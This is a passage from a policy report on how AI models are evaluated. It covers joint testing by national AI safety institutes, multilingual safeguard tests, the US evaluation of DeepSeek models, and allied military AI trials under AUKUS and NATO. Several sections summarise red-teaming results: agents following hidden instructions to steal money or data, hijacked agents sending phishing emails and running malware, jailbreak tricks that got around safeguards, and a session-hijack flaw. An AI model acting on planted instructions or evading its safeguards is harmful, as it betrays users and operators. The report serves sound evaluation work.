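On a benchmark of school maths problems, the American, British and Singaporean teams all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After swapping code and reading the model's answers together, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their programs picked out the final answer and in how much text they let the model write. Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent after the correction, close to the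 American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

Before the correction, Singapore's test seemed to show that the model had an error rate of 10.1 percent, but the true rate was closer to 3.8 percent. The test itself caused more than 60 percent of the apparent errors. A ministry that had commissioned tests only from that laboratory would have had no reason to suspect this.

The teams also gave the model a reading test that included questions with no answer, to see whether it would make one up. The score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The British team used basic instructions with no examples and scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and scored 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent longer refining its instructions, and scored 82.7. None of the teams had made a mistake on this test. The British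 score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a skilled user could get.

### Ten languages

For the next exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules. The institutes translated 699 English prompts into nine other languages. A third model graded the answers, and native speakers at the institutes then checked them.

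Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 percent. In several languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Human reviewers disagreed with the automatic grader most often in Japanese (18.9 percent of answers) and Telugu (15 percent).

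Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computer set-ups. Singapore also ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough to rely on a single run for the main analysis. Using one run was reasonable for a study of methods, but it gives little evidence of how often a model will change its answer.

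Britain led the hacking tests. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each puzzle. It also gave the model 13,000 questions, ten times each, that France had developed for its own use. France had to share this private material, which a government would be much slower to do for a rival.

This time the institutes agreed on their hacking prompts before they started, and they all used Inspect, a free British software toolkit. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this shortened the review and saved time they might have spent reconciling their results.

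### Agents, fraud and hacking

In July 2025 the network turned to testing agents, which can take harmful actions as well as describe them. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and bank accounts. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal money or data. In the rest, the agent could cause harm by being careless, for instance by emailing private information to someone with the same name as the intended recipient.

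*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model behaved safely in 46 percent of tasks on average, and the smaller one in 23 percent. Even the best of these results was below the worst category in the February exercise. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but the drop is large enough to suggest that a model that behaves well in conversation can still be a dangerous assistant. Some of the failures were due to incompetence, since the agents could not complete about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English.

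The automatic graders also did worse. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient. One judge noted that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded the result as an "outright refusal".

In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two more models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 puzzles. The United States did not take part, although the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office as contributing technical expertise, which meant running models as well as analysing the results.

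*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines the published reports on the joint tests to establish what each institute did. In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the main tests. Kenya and Canada translated, checked and analysed answers, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but the reports don't record either country running a model. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether the two countries preferred it that way. A partner that only marks other people's transcripts can't repeat the test if it doubts the result, which matters to a government that must decide whether to trust a model.

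### Why two laboratories disagree

Testers can change a model's score by changing the test settings, even if the model stays the same. Some settings affect the score more than others, and the July 2025 hacking tests are the best evidence of how much each one matters because the testers changed one setting at a time.

Prompts mattered less than in the 2024 reading test. When the testers added instructions to reason more carefully, one model's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5 to 62 percent, but they found no significant effect across all the tests. The difference is probably because the reading test rewarded answers in the right form, which a prompt can specify, while solving a hacking puzzle requires finding a single secret code, regardless of how the model phrases its answer.

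Removing tools also had little effect, because the models found workarounds. When the testers took away the tool for running Python programs, the models ran the same programs from the command line. This used far more text, so the main change was a higher running cost.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly affect a model's reported success rate. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 30 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report 30 percent, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 97 percent. The ten-attempt figure is the right one for judging what a patient hacker could do with the model, and the one-attempt figure is right for judging its reliability. Even a model that is right 90 percent of the time has only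 about a 35 percent chance of solving ten such problems in a row.

Testers also choose the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words. Raising it made one model clearly worse and barely affected the other. One model reached its limit on text in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit gave almost no improvement because the model mostly repeated itself.

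The tests also had ordinary faults. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, lost connections and similar problems in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's. Some of those puzzles were still solvable, so these figures overstate how many failures the faults caused, but both models should probably have scored higher.

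### What a common protocol can fix

In July 2026 the network published its first joint guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). The members had agreed on much of its content by February, when they released a list of shared practices and open questions. NIST, the US standards agency and CAISI's parent body, published that list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. So the United States has stayed involved despite missing the July 2025 exercise.

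The guide says that all testers should mark answers with the same criteria and the same graders, or the scores can't be compared. How far they should standardise the questions depends on what they want to know. They should use the same prompts to compare two models under identical conditions, but they may need a different prompt for each model to find out the most it can do.

Testers should not adjust their prompts using the same questions that produce their reported scores. NAAIMES recommends setting aside a handful of questions for early experiments, about 70 to 80 percent for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final test. A laboratory that adjusts and tests on the same questions can keep changing its prompts until they happen to suit those questions, and its score will then overstate how well the model would do on others.

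The guide also recommends that testers check automatic graders against human graders on a sample, and record the model's version, the settings and the company hosting it. The host matters because some companies run a compressed copy of a model, which saves money but can make it less capable. Even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, a model can give different answers to the same question.

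In the 2024 maths test, shared code and joint checking cut a gap of more than five points to 1.6, which suggests how much joint testing can achieve. But if three laboratories all used the puzzle with the wrong file name, they would get similar results that were all wrong. A common protocol removes the differences between laboratories but not the mistakes they share, so it helps to have at least one team build its test separately.

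The guide's scope is narrower than a military buyer would like. It covers automated tests of what a model can do, but not agents, attempts to break safeguards, how a model tends to behave when left to itself, how much it helps the person using it, or how to interpret the results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members want to deal with agents next. The French institute has advised testers with little money to start from the decision that their test will inform and ask what result would change it, which is also good advice for testers with more money.

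Adan and colleagues found no fourth network-wide exercise by October 2026, but smaller groups have continued to test together. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up the agent tests with a joint study of how agents leak sensitive data in routine work, when nobody is attacking them.

### Testing before release

All the models named in the first two exercises were already public. Britain and the United States have also tested some models together before release, which they can do only if the developer consents. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. That August, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

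The US and UK AI safety institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking puzzles, while the best earlier model they compared it with solved 35 percent. The testers also tried known tricks for getting around Claude's built-in safeguards, and most of them worked. The institutes stressed that their time and resources were limited and that the results were preliminary.

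Some tests only require the developer to let the institutes send questions to an unreleased model, but finding weaknesses in safeguards requires more access. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute versions of some models with the usual refusals removed, unpublished details of its safeguards, and the internal reasoning of the programs that watch for misuse. The American institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

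The EU's code of practice for AI developers provides for similar access. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must let qualified outside evaluators examine their riskiest models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or no evaluator is available. This access can include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards.

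It is hard to imagine an American company giving a Chinese ministry a model without its refusals or details of its safeguards, or a Chinese company giving them to the US government. A hostile user would want such a model, and could use the details to defeat the safeguards on the public version. The US–UK tests worked because both governments trusted each other with this access and the companies had commercial reasons to please both. Rival governments would probably have to settle for sending questions and seeing only the answers.

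### The American tests of DeepSeek

A government can test a model that its rival has published without the rival's consent. In September 2025 CAISI released *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, a report on three of the Chinese company's models. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI ran them on its own computers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's V3.1 trailed the best American model most in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read, which is a serious weakness for intelligence work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common trick for getting round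 safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.

The report's findings warrant caution, partly because the tester's own government had a stake in them. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, a score that depends on American judgements about which narratives are misleading. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the report a demonisation of DeepSeek and complained that it offered no evidence of back doors or spying.

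DeepSeek had given a different assessment in the journal *Nature* two weeks earlier. Its researchers rated the built-in safety of its R1 model as moderate, roughly equal to that of a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that extra filters made the model considerably safer. Both assessments could be right, because CAISI used newer American models for comparison and tested a downloaded model, which comes without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service. An army that downloaded the model would also lack those filters unless it built its own.

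One-sided testing of this kind is quick and needs no diplomacy. It also gives the rival a list of faults to repair. But it works only on what the rival chooses to publish, and no country is likely to publish its targeting software.

### How far the work reaches the military

None of the three network exercises tested a targeting tool, an early warning system or any other military product. The hacking tests came closest, and the network describes cybersecurity as a national security domain. The tests of hidden instructions and leaked data are also relevant to intelligence work, though the tasks involved bank accounts and email rather than intercepted messages.

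The testing methods are more likely to reach defence ministries than the results. Inspect and Singapore's toolkit, Moonshot, are free, so a military laboratory can use them without telling anyone. The institutes also have direct links to defence bodies in their own countries. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force on AI and national security that included the Defense Department. When Britain renamed its institute, the government said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. In France, the office that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister hosts the network's report on the February 2025 exercise on its website.

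The network told readers of that report not to use the results to judge whether any model was safe or fit for release. A defence ministry could reuse the test software and the lessons about grading, but it would need its own tasks and data, and people who know the job the model is supposed to do. It may also need to keep its test questions secret. The Canadian institute recommends openness about methods while withholding dangerous material such as hacking data sets. A ministry could likewise share its test methods with allies but withhold the questions.

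## Joint testing among allied militaries

Armed forces tested each other's equipment long before governments set up AI safety institutes. They already have agreements that settle details such as who pays for a test range and who may see the data. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a study for CSET, Stanley-Lockman (2021) reviewed the Pentagon's agreements with friendly countries to see which could support work on AI. She concluded that joint test and evaluation was important but that allies were neglecting it.

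### Agreements that allies already have

The agreements most useful for reliability cover test and evaluation. In 2021 the United States had them with Australia, Canada and nine European countries, as well as one with the whole Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. These agreements let a country pay to use another's test site, send its own staff to work there, and legally exchange test data. Stanley-Lockman suggests that allies could sell each other AI testing on the same terms. That would be quicker than building a joint test centre, because allies would not have to agree on a shared budget.

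Testing abroad can also reveal faults that testing at home misses. A detector that works well on an American desert range may perform poorly in Norwegian snow, and a trial in Norway would let its developers discover this before it is used in war.

Broader procurement agreements cover joint research and can include annexes that list exactly which technical data the partners may exchange. Two countries could therefore share software methods but withhold sensor recordings. The United States and Israel signed such an annex in 1970.

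Allies also lend each other staff. When Stanley-Lockman wrote, a Dutch officer was working in the Pentagon's AI centre and a British liaison officer in its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology. The American exchange scheme for military engineers and scientists bars participants from transferring technical data, so they mostly gain a better understanding of how their hosts work.

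Common standards let one country's systems read another's data. NATO has the largest office for military standards, and its members have already agreed on formats for images and data links. Stanley-Lockman would like the office to define how robust an AI system must be for a given operation, which civilian standards bodies have no reason to do. She also suggests requiring developers to record the lighting in their training images, since a model trained on pictures taken at noon may do badly at dusk.

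In November 2018, about 450 personnel from the Five Eyes countries took part in an exercise in Australia that tested software meant to let one person control 17 uncrewed vehicles. Engineers from four of the countries had written parts of the software. Japan and South Korea, by contrast, had no test and evaluation agreement with the United States in 2021, although both are American allies and would probably fight alongside American forces in a war with North Korea or China.

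### Why partners pool their trials

Suppose a targeting tool completes 1,000 trials without a failure. It may still have a rare fault that did not come up. If its true failure rate were 0.3 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance (0.997^1,000) of completing them all without a failure. Testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 percent.

In general, the highest failure rate p that n clean trials leave plausible at this level of confidence is the solution of

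(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When n is large, p is very close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

If three allies each run 1,000 trials without a failure and keep the results to themselves, each can claim a failure rate below 0.3 percent. If they pool the results, all three can claim a rate below 0.1 percent. To support that claim alone, each would have to run another 2,000 trials, which would require many more flights if every trial needs an aircraft.

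Pooling helps much less with very rare failures. To show that an early warning system raises a false alarm in fewer than one in a million checks, testers would need about three million checks with no false alarms. At one check a minute, that would take a single system nearly six years. Three allies with identical systems could do it in about two, but only if each check counted as an independent trial, and conditions usually change little from one quiet minute to the next.

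The calculation is valid only if every partner tests the same version of the model. If one of the three retrains the model before running its trials, the partners have 2,000 trials of the old version and 1,000 of the new one. They can't add these together without evidence that the retraining made no difference.

The trials must also match the conditions in which soldiers will use the model. If 2,900 of the 3,000 trials took place in clear weather and 100 in rain, again with no failures, the partners can claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent for that mixture of weather. For an operation in the rain, only the 100 trials in rain are relevant, and they support a rate below about 3 percent.

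Finally, the trials must be independent. A drone that films the same tank from the same angle for ten seconds produces hundreds of images, but not hundreds of separate tests. If the 3,000 trials were really 300 situations repeated ten times each, and the model always did the same thing in each situation, they would support only the claim that the rate is below 1 percent. Three allies who buy the same simulator may have this problem without noticing, because each will repeat the others' scenarios.

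Partners also have to report all their failures. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent, so an ally who leaves one out makes the model look considerably safer than it is.

### The AUKUS trials

Australia, Britain and the United States have done the most visible joint military work on AI, under their 2021 defence pact, AUKUS. The pact's second part, known as Pillar 2, covers advanced technology, including AI and autonomous vehicles.

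| Date | Place | What the partners tested |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Upavon, England | Drones that find and track military vehicles |
| Late 2023 | South Australia | Robotic ground vehicles under electronic and laser attack |
| February and March 2024 | United States | Drones from all three countries finding targets for simulated strikes |
| July 2025 | Australia | Submarine detection on a patrol aircraft |
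| Mid-2026 | Salisbury Plain, England | Swarms of up to six drones searching woodland |

More than 70 people took part in a trial at Upavon in which British and Australian drones looked for vehicles, including a British tank and an armoured carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), the teams developed and tested models together, exchanged them between countries, and retrained them in flight to recognise new targets. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) describes this as the first time the three AUKUS countries had put jointly developed AI on each other's autonomous systems for a reconnaissance mission under Pillar 2.

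The trial in South Australia was closer to a test of reliability, because one partner tried to make the others' machines fail. Britain and the United States supplied unarmed robotic vehicles. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic jamming and lasers and interfered with their navigation, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). The UK government reported that the vehicles carried out "a large number of missions", such as scouting a route, under these conditions. A foreign attacker is more likely to find new weaknesses than a developer testing his own vehicle, because the developer already knows where he has strengthened it.

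In February and March 2024, according to Janes, the three countries took part in Project Convergence, a large American exercise. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace while a joint team on the ground retrained the drones' models. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes a system that lets a human operator "locate, disable and destroy" targets, but the Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the strikes were simulated. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained AI only on American operational data.

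Sharing training data can interfere with pooling test results. The partners need to agree beforehand which recordings to keep out of training, just as civilian testers set questions aside for the final test.

A program for hunting submarines is the best example of a joint model moving from research towards use. All three countries fly the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that drops sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. In 2024 a Pentagon official, Michael Horowitz, said a jointly written algorithm would let each country process data from the others' sonobuoys, according to Breaking Defense's *P-8 trilateral algorithm to hit field this year* (2024). The partners first deployed such algorithms on an Australian P-8A in July 2025. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* says they locate and identify submarines faster than human operators working alone. An Australian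 officer who worked on the project called the AI "a helper, not a decider" in the department's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

The trials continued in 2026 with a three-week experiment on Salisbury Plain, where soldiers from the three countries sent drones to search woodland in almost constant rain. The soldiers repeatedly confirmed what the models had found in order to improve the models. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reports that the partners had increased the number of drones from two to six since earlier exercises. The experiment ended with assessed missions, but the account doesn't give their scores.

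The official accounts of the 2023 and 2024 trials give no scores either. They don't say how many vehicles the drones found or missed, how often they mistook a civilian car for a tank, or how many robotic vehicles finished their missions under attack. The omission is understandable, because these figures would be useful to an enemy, but without them outsiders can tell only that the three countries' systems worked together, not how reliable they were. The Australian department's claim about the submarine program concerns speed, and a quick analysis of sonobuoy data is not much use if it mistakes a whale for a submarine.

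The trials also show why it is difficult to add together partners' test results for AI. Their organisers are proudest of retraining models in the field and passing them to partners within hours. Each retrained model is a new version, so the count of clean trials restarts at zero unless the partners can show that the old results still apply. Quick retraining is very useful when the enemy changes his camouflage, but a model retrained only hours earlier can't have much of a test record.

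### What AUKUS has delivered

*AUKUS* (Pollard, 2026), a British defence minister's written answer to Parliament in June 2026, sets out the scope of the three countries' agreement on resilient AI. The agreement includes evaluating and improving the "resilience and dependability" of autonomous systems. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations look ahead to 2026* (2026) lists a shared test environment for simulating real operations among the year's plans. If the three countries build it, it could improve reliability more than another field exercise would, because they could run each new version of a model through the same scenarios before using it.

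Much of the political attention has since moved to underwater drones. On 30 May 2026, the three defence ministers announced the first "signature project" of Pillar 2, which will develop sensors and weapons for these drones. According to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*, the first should be in service by 2027. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* describes the partners' joint tests of uncrewed vessels in San Diego in the autumn.

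Critics doubt that this activity leads to enough equipment. The House of Commons Defence Committee found in April 2026 that AUKUS Pillar 2 had to restore its credibility "after a disappointing start". In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Bryce Barros points out that a successful experiment does not by itself give soldiers anything to use. He wants the partners to start from a shared military problem, agree on what a solution must do, and judge it by how well it meets those requirements and how quickly it reaches the first users.

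His first measure would help reliability as well as delivery. Without an agreed requirement, nobody can say whether a trial was a failure, and three countries can't combine their failure counts if each defines failure differently. His second measure could work against the first if officials ran fewer trials to meet a deadline.

### NATO's principles and its certification standard

NATO began with rules of conduct rather than trials. In its 2021 AI strategy, members committed to six principles for using AI: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. NATO then created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help members apply the principles (NATO, 2022).

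On 7 February 2023 the board started work on a certification standard for AI and data projects. The standard was meant to be easy to use, include quality controls, and help companies and institutions across the alliance show that new projects respected international law and NATO's values. The board planned to finish it by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023).

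It is unclear whether the board met that deadline or whether anyone was certifying military AI against the standard in 2026. The announcement specified neither a maximum failure rate nor a test that a system would have to pass. A certificate based on principles could confirm that a developer had tested a model, kept proper records and provided a way to turn it off. These requirements are sensible and would help allies read each other's paperwork, but a targeting tool could satisfy all of them and still make too many mistakes for a particular operation.

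In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO promised testing throughout a system's life, using "NATO and/or national certification procedures". Under this wording, a member could use a common NATO procedure, its own, or both. The wording does not oblige France to accept a model because Germany has passed it.

### The AI Partnership for Defense

The AI Partnership for Defense is looser still. The Pentagon's AI centre founded it in September 2020 so that friendly defence ministries could share their experience. It grew from 13 countries to 16, including some that were outside NATO when they joined, such as Finland, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden. It is not based on a treaty, and Stanley-Lockman thinks this informality allowed it to bring in a wider group.

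The first two meetings covered ethical principles and data preparation. The third, in May 2021, covered recruitment and training (JAIC, *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense*). Later meetings discussed working with industry, data quality and how to buy AI. Members first met in person at the tenth meeting, in October 2024. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over from JAIC, reports in *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) that they worked in closed sessions on hypothetical cases of responsible AI use.

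These conversations are useful, particularly for small ministries that can't afford a large AI staff, but the public summaries don't mention any joint test of a model. The partnership has mostly produced shared habits and contacts, which may help when two members later want to run a trial under a test and evaluation agreement.

Officials at the eleventh meeting, on 25 June 2025, presented examples of how their forces used AI (CDAO (2025)). The post about it was still the newest on CDAO's blog that December, and it is uncertain whether the group met in 2026. CDAO, which hosts the group, had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until the Pentagon moved it under the research and engineering chief in 2025. Some analysts feared that its work would get less attention as a result, but one of its senior officials told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the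 office now works faster.

### What stops allies from pooling results

Secrecy is a problem even among the closest allies. Breaking Defense explains that sonobuoy recordings are highly sensitive within the Five Eyes because they show what a country can hear, where it has placed its sensors and which submarines it is following. Stanley-Lockman expects partners to hesitate to share test results that expose their systems' weaknesses, although the other partners need those results most.

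Export rules slow joint testing. Governments control military software and technical knowledge as well as hardware, so an engineer may need permission to explain a fault to a foreign colleague. The AUKUS countries already allow some defence trade between themselves without licences. National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026) reports that they committed in May 2026 to widening that arrangement, which implies that it did not yet cover everything they wanted to exchange.

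Governments may not own the information they want to share. Stanley-Lockman notes that most American defence contracts leave data rights with the contractor, so two ministries that agree to share test results may still need a company's consent. The company may fear that a foreign competitor will learn how its model works, or that future customers will see a list of the model's failures.

The same test result can be a success for one ally and a failure for another because their rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force, differ. Suppose a model correctly identifies an enemy truck but fails to detect a civilian beside it. A force that uses the model only to find vehicles may record a success, while one that uses it to propose strikes will probably record a failure. The partners can solve this by recording the model's inputs and outputs and letting each country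 score the outputs by its own rules.

Frequent updates are probably the hardest obstacle, because better paperwork does not remove them. If a supplier changes its model every month, three allies may spend most of that month collecting evidence about a version that is about to be replaced. Recorded data can help, because allies that keep the images from earlier trials can run the new model on them overnight and check for new mistakes. This works well for a program that only labels pictures, but less well for a drone that chooses where to fly, because a new version may take a different route and encounter things that nobody recorded.

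Partners can reduce several of these problems by moving the model instead of the data. Each ally could run the same version on its own secret recordings at home, then report only the number of independent trials, the conditions and the number of failures. Stanley-Lockman describes a related method, federated learning, in which each partner trains a shared model on its own data without handing it over. She cites an estimate that this needs about ten times as much computing as training on data in one place. Testing should take far less computing because it involves only running the model, not training it. The supplier would still have to let the model cross a border, and the partners would have to trust each other's counts.

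A common data format would also help, since an ally can't run a shared model on recordings it can't read. *Common Knowledge* (Flisi, 2025), an article in the US Army's acquisition magazine, describes how the three AUKUS countries have been working since 2021 to standardise and share battlefield sensor data.

### Whether one ally accepts another's results

Allies seem to share evidence more readily than decisions. After Project Convergence, Britain planned to put the technology onto "national platforms" once it had been proven. The published accounts of the AUKUS trials leave open who decides that it has been proven. Even in this group, each country determines how its ministry makes that decision.

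The way allies test older equipment may indicate how far they would rely on each other's tests of military AI. The Pentagon has a programme for testing mature products from allied countries before it buys them, and about 280 of its projects over 40 years led to a purchase. American officials plainly value what their allies build, but they have kept a budget for checking it themselves, even though one aim of the programme is to avoid needless duplication. Allies also have agreements under which one government checks the quality of a contractor's work for another. These arrangements show that a country can rely on a foreign inspector to check some things, such as whether a factory followed the agreed process, while still wanting to judge for itself whether the product suits its forces.

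Allies have good technical reasons to repeat some tests. The civilian institutes found that three competent teams could get different scores from the same model, so a second team may catch an error in the first team's method. Allies also operate in different conditions. The submarine program runs on the same type of aircraft in all three countries, but sound travels differently in the warm, shallow water off northern Australia than in the cold, deep Atlantic. Britain can't safely assume that an Australian result holds in both.

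An ally doesn't have to repeat all of its partners' tests. Suppose Britain receives records of 3,000 clean trials from its partners and runs 100 more in the Atlantic. If the failure rate there is really 3 percent, Britain has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, which should be enough reason to stop and investigate. If the rate is 0.5 percent, five times the limit that its partners' trials support, there is about a 61 percent chance that 100 trials will show no failures. A small repeat test can catch a model that does very badly in new surroundings, but Britain would need about 600 clean trials of its own to rule out a failure rate of 0.5 percent in the Atlantic.

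## How a military decides that a model is reliable enough

An ally's trial records or a rival's test methods can keep an unfit model out of service only if someone with the power to reject the model uses them. In the United States, several offices share that power, and some of them are also under orders to field new equipment quickly.

### From requirement to battlefield in the United States

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that finds enemy vehicles and attacks them without asking its operator. Suppose also that Britain and Norway have found in joint tests that similar detectors mistake snow-covered buses for armoured vehicles. The table shows where the Army could use that finding.

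| Stage | How the finding could enter | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A maximum error rate in snow | The service that wants the drone |
| Developmental testing | Snow scenes in the test data | Engineers and programme managers |
| Operational testing | A trial in snow, with buses present | Testers, and the officials who decide whether to buy |
| Review before fielding | Evidence for the reviewers | Senior officials and military lawyers |
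| Use | A warning to units going somewhere cold | The commander |
| Updates | A repeat of the snow trial after retraining | Programme managers and the commander |

The finding is cheapest to use at the first stage, because nobody has built anything yet. A requirement that mentions snow also means testers must look for the fault later. Requirements don't always cover such matters, though. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were still at an early stage, so their requirements may improve.

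In developmental testing, engineers check whether a drone meets its specification. In operational testing, soldiers use it under realistic conditions. An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing for selected programmes. It can tell the defence secretary and Congress that a weapon doesn't work, but cannot veto the weapon.

This drone would also need a special review, because it would choose its own targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the rules. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its stated aim is to reduce the probability and consequences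 of failures, and it requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts.

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* describes this review as an addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon receives. Some weapons are exempt, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review.

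The tests still take place under that waiver, but the people most likely to ask whether they were good enough are no longer involved. If the testers missed a British or Norwegian finding, everyone after them would probably miss it too.

The 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to help them. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

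After the military fields the drone, a commander can still decline to use it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders must use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. A commander would have to know about the buses to exercise that care in Norway.

The Army would also have to retest the drone after a significant change, such as retraining its model, to make sure that it still behaved as intended. The rule is sensible but would be hard to follow at the pace of retraining in the AUKUS trials. Faults in the field also go unnoticed unless somebody is watching for them, and three of the ten officials in the GAO survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

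### Software that is not a weapon

Most of the AI described so far would never reach that senior review, because the directive covers weapons. A chatbot that drafts intelligence reports is not a weapon, and neither is a program that proposes targets for a person to approve. The chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship would not have needed the review, even though the report nearly led to an armed boarding.

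CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. The review would then cover software that proposes targets, along with a great deal of other software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* makes a more modest proposal to tighten the existing terms, which people routinely confuse.

For AI outside the directive, the Pentagon relies heavily on the six tenets of responsible AI it set out in a 2021 memo. They include verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies on shared norms. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that people in the department understood the tenets to be important but that these were not a formal instruction, KJZZ reports.

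Few people have the job of promoting these tenets. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts that month. Three people could hardly have followed all 378 uses, though the individual services and agencies do most of the checking.

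The department's own offices also struggle to share what they learn. A council for exchanging advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. In a separate review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, GAO recommended that the department and the other three agencies systematically collect lessons from such purchases.

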